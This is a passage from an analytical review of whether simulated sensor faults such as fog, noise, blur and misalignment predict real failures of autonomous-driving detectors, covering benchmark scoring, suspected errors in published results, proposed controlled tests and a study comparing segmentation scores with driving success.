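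The detector scored 15.0 on the real blurred images and between 23.3 and 29.6 on the simulated ones, excluding the score of 38.8. Even if the scores had matched, it would have been because the two kinds of damage happened to be equally severe. A remedy for one, such as smoothing the image, would still make the other worse.

Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30 percent of the real one. This is a loose standard, because if the real score is 54, a simulated score anywhere from 38 to 70 would count as good. That range is much wider than the gap between a mediocre detector and an excellent one.

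The rule can also favor a simulator that leaves the data unchanged. For Focals Conv with LIDAR and camera together, the closest match Wang and colleagues report is *Robo3D*'s strong light, with a score of 34.09, against 32.04 on real data. *Robo3D* has exactly the same score for tunnels and for misalignment, so its strong-light data also appears to be undamaged.

Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. Wang and colleagues report that after training on simulated data, PointPillars had the same scores in real fog as in *Robo3D*'s simulated fog, to two decimal places, for the LIDAR and both radars. They present this as a close match, but the scores also equal the simulated-fog scores of the detector trained on clean data, which is a different network. Focals Conv and PointPillars also have identical LIDAR scores in real fog, 37.63 in 3D and 50.41 in the bird's-eye view.

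Low scores are also unreliable because KITTI's original metric averages precision over eleven recall levels, so a handful of correct boxes can produce a score of 9.09, one eleventh of 100. The camera detector scored 9.09 in real moderate snow.

S2R-Bench provides little evidence on whether simulators rank detectors correctly, because it tests only one LIDAR detector and one fusion detector. In real light snow, PointPillars scored 54.1 and Focals Conv scored 44.2, but in all three simulations PointPillars was level or slightly behind.

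### Changing the sensor and nothing else

All these comparisons are limited because the real recordings differ from the clean ones in more than the sensor fault. A convincing test would record the same scene twice, changing only the sensor's condition.

The RESOLVE dataset contains recordings of the same traffic from LIDAR scanners with different numbers of beams. Thinning the point clouds in software to imitate scanners with fewer beams was too harsh at 16 beams and too mild at 64.

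An equivalent test for camera noise would be easy to run. A parked test car could photograph a row of parked vehicles at normal exposure, then again with a sixteenth of the exposure time and sixteen times the gain. The pictures would be equally bright, but the random error from counting photons would be four times as large relative to the signal. Since nothing in the scene moves, the same labels would work for both sets of pictures. The tester could measure the standard deviation of the added noise, apply Gaussian noise of the same strength to the normal pictures, and compare a detector's loss on the real and synthetic noisy pictures. None of the studies above does this, so they leave largely unexamined whether Gaussian image noise is a realistic test for detectors.

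The same design is possible for weather in a fog chamber, where the operator can add and clear fog around the same objects. DENSE includes about 1,500 samples with 3D boxes from such a chamber. Scoring the detectors on these scenes both in fog and in clear air could show how much of the large drop in the fog table above is due to fog.

### Faults that noise and downsampling leave out

Many faults that engineers report from real vehicles resemble neither random errors nor missing rows. The table lists faults from papers by Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues.

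| Fault | Reported cause | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lens or scanner window | splattered dirt, snow, ice, water drops | the same region is missing or smeared in frame after frame |
| Misted lens | moving between warm and cold air | the whole image is soft until the lens clears |
| Crosstalk | another LIDAR working nearby | a few points land metres from any surface |
| Frozen or late data | failure of the clock that synchronises the sensors | a clean frame from the wrong moment |
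| Lost sensor | fault in the on-board computer | no data for a time |
| Misalignment | vibration, bumpy roads | all points shift together against the image |

Some sensor faults, such as a frozen camera frame, are very different from noise. The frozen image is sharp, and a detector would find every car in it. But at 50 kilometres an hour the vehicle covers about 7 metres in half a second, so if the frame is half a second old, a parked car ahead is about 7 metres nearer than the detector reports. Measures of image quality would not reveal this fault, because the image is out of date but not degraded.

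Misalignment can build up slowly. Dong and colleagues mention that the team behind the ONCE driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day. A privately owned car would presumably go much longer between calibrations.

Software can imitate most of these faults, and the larger benchmarks include many of them. But a simulated fault usually lacks the conditions that accompany the real one. Snow that blocks a scanner also covers the cars it scans, while a simulator that adds flakes to a scan from a clear day leaves those cars clean. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that a vehicle can meet bad weather and an unusual object at the same time.

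The real faults also last from one frame to the next, while software draws new random noise for every frame. Benchmarks like KITTI-C don't measure this difference because they score each frame separately. Suppose noise makes a detector miss any given car in 30 percent of frames, independently each time. At ten frames a second, the chance of missing it for a particular half second is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, so a system that remembers recent detections will rarely lose the car. If dirt on the window instead hides 30 percent of the cars completely, the detector's recall is still 70 percent, but each hidden car stays hidden for as long as it remains behind the dirt.

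Real misses are less independent than this because a detector tends to miss the same distant car repeatedly. Still, two faults with equal AP can pose very different dangers.

### From frame scores to failures of the whole system

A detector's score is also an imperfect predictor of how the vehicle using it will behave. Within a difficulty class, AP gives every labelled object the same weight, so missing a car that is pulling away counts as much as missing one that has stopped ahead. AP also does not measure how the vehicle would use the detections.

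Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied the same image corruptions to single frames and to whole drives. On single frames, they used mean intersection over union to measure how well the segmentation network SegFormer labelled the pixels of computer-rendered street scenes. For whole drives, DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end without leaving its lane or running out of time. They tested every corruption at five strengths and set the strongest at the last level where they could still make out the scene.

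| Corruption | Segmentation score | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 0.62 | 96% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

Noise was among the most harmful corruptions for segmentation and among the least harmful for driving. Snow and stronger colours barely affected the segmentation network but caused many driving failures. Across the 31 corruptions that have all three scores, the correlation between the segmentation score and the success rate is 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. Even the success rates in the two simulators correlate only weakly, at 0.30, although the driving network has the same design in both.

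This result shows that the harm a corruption does to one perception task poorly predicts the harm it does to another, and a corruption benchmark usually measures only one task. A segmentation network needs fine detail along the edges of objects, while a driving network may need little more than the position of the lane, which is still easy to detect under noise. Because a different network does the driving, the result doesn't directly test whether frame scores predict failures. A direct test would put one detector inside a driving system and measure both its AP and the system's crashes under the same corruptions.

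Success rates can also hide poor driving. Most Udacity drives succeeded under Gaussian noise, but in the successful drives the car's jitter within its lane, a measure of how unsteadily it steers, rose from 2.8 to 44.8 percent. A passenger would notice, and some of those drives might have failed on a narrower road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also used the corruptions for training, which does not require the corruptions to predict real failures. After brief further training on corrupted images, SegFormer's score in simulated rain rose from 0.385 to 0.650, and DAVE-2's success rate there rose from 42 to 78 percent. Some of the gain must come from something other than the corruptions, because both networks also improved in clear conditions, SegFormer from 0.663 to 0.718 and DAVE-2 from 64 to 78 percent. The further training also added new scenes and roads, and Lambertenghi and colleagues did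 not train a comparison network on these without the corruptions.
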